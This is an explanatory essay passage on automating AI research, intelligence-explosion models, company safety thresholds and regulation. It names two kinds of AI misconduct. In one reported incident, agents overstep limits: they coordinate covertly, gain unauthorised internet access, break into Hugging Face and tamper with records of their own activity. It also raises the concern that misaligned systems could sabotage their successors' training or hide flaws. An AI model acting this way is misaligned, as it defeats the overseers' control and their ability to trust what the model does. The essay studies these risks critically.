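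Using the average of the central estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, which is Cowan's ten years of research in one. Their model assumes that doubling the number of researchers at work more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas economists usually assume that it less than doubles it, because researchers get in each other's way. Under the simpler formula above, the tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years with the same r of about 1.4, or about three years with r = 1.2, and in the latter case software would have to become a million times more efficient on the way. Progress may well reach physical limits first, and Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1.

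The data behind r are poor. Ho and Whitfill (2025) themselves write in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that empirical work on the question has used flawed data and models. They measured research labour by counting the people who had published in a field, which is inaccurate if the important ideas came from a neighbouring field. Computing power also grew throughout the period, so some of the progress credited to research may be due to bigger computers, which would make estimates of r too high. But most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low. The true value of r could therefore be above or below 1.

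Oxford philosopher Toby Ord questions the equations in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He points out that many models treat better AI as more AI labour, so they describe an explosion in the number of workers rather than in their intelligence. They also tend to leave out the generation time, which is how long one cycle of the feedback loop takes. Ord shows that capabilities can't grow towards infinity within a finite time, as some models predict, unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Training a frontier model can take three months or more.

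Developers can improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, and more efficient training takes less time, so the generation time can shrink, though how far is unknown. But an explosion could be dangerous long before any limit on generation time mattered. At four generations a year, each ten times as efficient as the last, software would become 10,000 times as efficient in a year. Ord's result weakens the most extreme predictions but is still consistent with many alarming ones.

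### Oversight at that speed

In 2025, before anyone had fully automated AI research, Autoscience's staff already had trouble keeping up with its systems' papers. Cowan told Buntz that new studies might soon build on earlier ones that nobody had read. An error in one unread paper could then pass into many others.

The problem grows with the number of systems. At Clune's estimate of 15 hours a paper, a hundred thousand systems like the AI Scientist would write 160,000 papers a day. If a careful reading took two hours, reading them all would take 40,000 people working full time.

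People don't have to read everything to stay in control, though. They can read a sample, use other AI systems as checkers, and restrict what the automated researchers can do. Autoscience took the last approach when it blocked Carl from using outside computing power or collecting its own data. Such a block works even if nobody understands the research, as long as the system can't get around it, but it doesn't catch false results or flaws built into the next model.

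Blocks can also fail. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in 2026 in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Instead, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and tried to tamper with records of their own activity. These were frontier agents working on hacking tasks, so we can't infer from the incident how Carl behaves, but it shows that a developer can lose control of a large group of agents inside its own systems. Chan and colleagues also worry that misaligned systems could corrupt the training of their successors, and that people who no longer do the research would lose the expertise to notice.

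Another possible answer is to keep people in the research process. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) argue that developers should build AI to do research with people, and that this would be safer and faster than full automation. They contrast this goal with systems that mass-produce papers, citing the AI Scientist, which Foerster helped create. Their claim about speed is plausible as long as people have better research judgment than AI. If that changes, people will slow the work down. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push companies to automate as fast as they can.

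### What researchers expect

Many researchers close to the work take the danger seriously. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They are not a representative sample of the field, because the team found many of the 182 people it invited through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and some participants recommended others.

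The interviewees were less sure about the explosion itself. Field writes that 16 of the 25 expressed doubt at some point about the "recursive" part, the idea that improvements would lead to further improvements. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers. Interviewees attributed the gap to company staff seeing rapid progress first-hand, believers tending to join AI companies, and commercial hype. A person can doubt the explosion and, without contradiction, still rank it among the worst risks, because even a small chance of losing control of AI is serious.

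More evidence may not bring the two sides together soon. Toner and colleagues found that each camp at the CSET workshop could explain away results that seemed to favour the other. Sceptics can say that AI has automated the tasks that are easiest to specify and check and that progress will soon stall, while believers can attribute a stall to temporary faults in the tools. Companies also hold much of the relevant evidence, and 17 of Field and colleagues' interviewees expected them to keep their best research systems increasingly to themselves.

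Forecasts remained far apart in November 2026, after a year of rapid progress. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. Two weeks after that prediction, in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040. Both forecasts concern AI as a whole, which depends far more on frontier models than on systems like Carl. Patel changed position largely because of AI's advances in mathematics, so the forecast depends on how similar choosing what to research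 is to proving theorems.

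## AI research ability as a threshold in safety frameworks

Developers of frontier models publish safety frameworks that set out which safeguards each model capability requires. The frameworks define capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability at which a developer must strengthen its safeguards or halt. According to the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets each threshold at the minimum ability a model would need to cause such harm.

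The method is easy to follow for biological weapons, where ability leads fairly directly to harm. AI research does no direct harm, but Anthropic added a threshold for it in October 2024 because a model that can do it could bring advances faster than the company could evaluate and address their risks. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, adds that AI research alone could make all the other threats on the company's list develop very quickly. Suppose that models will be able to help design new pathogens in two years at the usual pace of progress, and that good safeguards take a year to build. At five times that pace, models will have the ability in under five months, before the safeguards are ready.

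### Replacing researchers or speeding up research

Some definitions depend on whether AI could replace a company's researchers, others on whether it has sped up progress. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for what the company calls AI self-improvement, High and Critical. The April 2025 text appears to be the latest, although OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would change the framework. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, still has critical levels for machine learning research, but their wording may have changed since 2025.

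| Company and level | Replacing researchers | Speeding up progress |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | As much help as a strong mid-career research engineer would give each of its researchers, compared with 2024 | No separate test |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research scientist | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Anthropic | All its research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost | Twice the rate of progress, plausibly due in large part to automated research |
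| Google DeepMind (2025 wording) | Any team at Google working to improve AI, at similar cost | Progress substantially faster than the historical rate |

Where a company has both a speed test and a staff-replacement test, meeting either is enough, and AI could meet one without the other. By Amdahl's law, a company that fully automates half of its research doubles its pace, so it could meet Anthropic's speed test while still needing much of its staff. To reach OpenAI's fivefold speed-up, a company would have to automate 80% of its research. AI could also replace every researcher but barely speed up progress if experiments had to wait for computing power.

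Anthropic compares the rate of progress both with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest rate it saw over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. Gains compound, so doubling the rate squares the year's gain. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain, a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

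In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that AI does not cross the threshold merely by keeping progress from slowing down, reasoning that such a trend would probably continue rather than accelerate. This makes sense for a threshold meant to catch the start of an intelligence explosion, but oversight can fail without an explosion. If AI did most of the research, people could lose the expertise to check it even if the pace stayed the same.

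### What follows from crossing

OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. Google DeepMind (2025) extended its safety reviews for advanced research models to large-scale use inside the company. Internal use matters because a model can automate its developer's research without being released.

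Anthropic's threshold has weaker consequences than it once had. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy to separate what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour, and systematically test its models' alignment. It recommends that developers across the industry go further and make a strong argument that even their own chief executives couldn't misuse the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models don't have dangerous goals.

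Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors with comparable models have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Otherwise, it argues, a careful company that stops alone lets the least careful companies set the pace. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the rewritten policy broke promises on which people had based important decisions. Anthropic's argument is coherent, but every company that distrusts its rivals can make it, and if they all do, none of them will stop.

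### Whether Anthropic's models have crossed

Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research as low in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September. It judged the model to be well below its human researchers and engineers, and the model's effect on the pace of research to be in line with current trends. METR (2026) based its own preliminary assessment of Mythos 5.1 on scores from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. It also ran a few tests, including one of open-ended research and one of training a small language model quickly on a limited budget. METR (2026) was uncertain about the next model, Mythos 5.2, but thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

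The speed test is harder to settle. METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, after spending 11 weeks with the company's data on models, computing power and staffing and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the doubling applies to well-defined tasks and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis of the benchmarks. It fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

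In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

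Anthropic nevertheless decided in November that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger the threat model for automated research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputes the decision, citing METR's estimate from a few days earlier. The policy's wording partly supports Anthropic, since the threshold concerns AI capabilities in aggregate and METR measured mostly tasks with clear answers. But the threshold also covers a doubling that Anthropic merely expects, and METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic is at best very close to the threshold, and its measurements are much too imprecise to show whether it has crossed it.

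### Carl's record against the definitions

Carl's 2025 record meets none of the definitions in the table. It comes closest to one that Anthropic no longer uses, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. Anthropic made this the lower of two levels when it split its threshold at the end of March 2025, four weeks after Autoscience's announcement.

Carl could do part of a junior researcher's job, such as writing short papers. Junior researchers also repair other people's code, look after experiments for months and change direction when a colleague finds a flaw. Autoscience disclosed nothing that shows Carl doing these things, and staff could end Carl's projects and still corrected its citations. Doing the job "fully" is a high bar, and the current thresholds are higher still. They require an AI that can replace a whole team or an entire research staff, or one that is a superhuman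 scientist.

OpenAI's High level is less demanding, but it depends on how much a model helps OpenAI's own researchers, and there is no sign that they used Carl, although Carl ran partly on OpenAI's models. The speed tests require comparing a developer's progress with and without automation, and a few accepted papers can't provide that comparison.

A workshop paper can't show that a model is below a threshold either, since a model that writes poor papers might still make training code much faster. The software around a model also affects what it can do. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had omitted basic techniques such as sampling many answers and keeping the best. Autoscience later used a similar technique with its own systems. If a start-up can get more out of a model than its developer did in testing, the developer has underestimated the model.

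Frontier models soon approached the entry-level threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it published the rewritten policy, and the current version has no entry-level threshold. The removal looks like a way to avoid crossing the threshold, though Anthropic had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for its more capable models whether or not they crossed it. The current policy also covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings under a separate threshold.

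### Firms that build on others' models

Safety frameworks bind only the companies that adopt them. OpenAI's rules can affect a customer such as Autoscience indirectly, for instance by delaying a model's release or restricting access to it. They don't require the customer to test its own automated researcher or limit how many copies it runs. Autoscience voluntarily restricted Carl's access to cloud computing and outside data.

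State law leaves much the same gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must report critical safety incidents, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

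Autoscience almost certainly falls outside both laws. If a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million, ten times the company's seed funding. Using another company's model through an API does not count as training it. Autoscience is also very unlikely to have $500 million in revenue.

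The laws resemble the frameworks partly because, as GovAI notes, the frameworks were a foundation for them. Sparing small firms is also deliberate. Anthropic recommends that regulators avoid burdening smaller developers unnecessarily. Sparing them is reasonable for firms that improve fraud detection models, because their systems don't produce the next frontier model.

The exemption is harder to defend if a small firm finds a much better way to train general-purpose models and sells or publishes it. A frontier developer could adopt the method within weeks. If automated research elsewhere doubled Anthropic's progress, Anthropic's speed test could register the change, because the wording doesn't require Anthropic's own models to have done the research. But the test would register it only after the method had spread, and the firm that found the method would have had no duty to warn anyone.

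### Self-assessment, vague terms and late warnings

Critics object that companies decide for themselves whether they have crossed their thresholds. A post titled *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that, in its report on GPT-5.5, OpenAI named outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and deliberate underperformance, but none for self-improvement. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April revision, calls the new section on governance thin and criticises the company's reliance on internal judgment.

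In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. This is a substantial change, but evaluating safeguards is different from deciding whether a model has crossed the self-improvement threshold.

Anthropic's policy requires outside review of its Risk Reports when they cover models past the automated research threshold and the public version omits important information. The weakness is that this requirement depends on Anthropic itself first concluding that a model has crossed the threshold. However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request a review at any time, and Anthropic gave METR access without having declared the threshold crossed.

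METR (2026), an outside reviewer, found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The staff survey behind that conclusion had a small sample and coarse questions, and the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. Reviewers can publish such findings, but Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

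Vague definitions make self-assessment worse. According to the post on OpenAI's red line, the company gives no criterion for a "superhuman" research scientist and never defines the safeguards that Critical requires. The cybersecurity threshold has already drawn a similar complaint. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if this didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold worked. That September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a model Critical for the first time, for cybersecurity, which the company assesses separately from self-improvement.

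Anthropic admits that its own threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and revised the definition in April and July 2026. The companies can fairly argue that a test fixed years ahead may measure the wrong thing. Anthropic dropped prespecified evaluations in 2024 because they could miss new risks or indicate danger too early. But flexible definitions are easiest to reinterpret when a model nears the threshold, which is when a company has the most to lose by stopping.

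A threshold can also come too late. OpenAI's speed test is met only after several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace, and three such months would contain fifteen months of progress at the 2024 pace. OpenAI's other Critical test, a superhuman research scientist, is supposed to give earlier warning but is vaguer. Google DeepMind has added tracked capability levels to spot risks earlier, and applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. These measures help only if the company judges its models correctly. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

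### Proposals to pace automated development

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools would address Anthropic's argument about careless rivals, because a company risks less by slowing down if it can verify that the others are slowing down too.

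Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

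An advantage of the wait over the capability thresholds is that it applies without proof that research has doubled in speed, but it still depends on what counts as "much stronger". The wait is also short, although at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons would grow by roughly 45% to 75% in 60 to 90 days. Evaluators could find an obvious danger in that time, but a model that hides its flaws might pass.

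David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Outside testing and government approval cost a newcomer more, relative to its size, than Anthropic. But the wait is a poor example of capture, because it would delay the leading company most and give its rivals time to catch up.

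OpenAI changed its own procedures without waiting for a law. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally the documents would amount to a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI concedes that it can't yet match the rigour of those industries.

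In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The first review, which OpenAI still conducts under its own rules, is the most relevant to automated research because it comes before the model can do much of the company's work.

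Representative Greg Casar would go further, and in September he and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. According to Reason's article on the bill (November 2026), Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would be hard to define because AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies. Banning any use of AI to improve AI would outlaw ordinary engineering, but if the ban covered only full automation, companies could still automate everything except a final human approval.

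Such a ban could still cover firms that the other rules miss. If Congress defined the offence by the activity rather than by revenue or computing power, the ban could apply to Autoscience, given its founder's stated aims.
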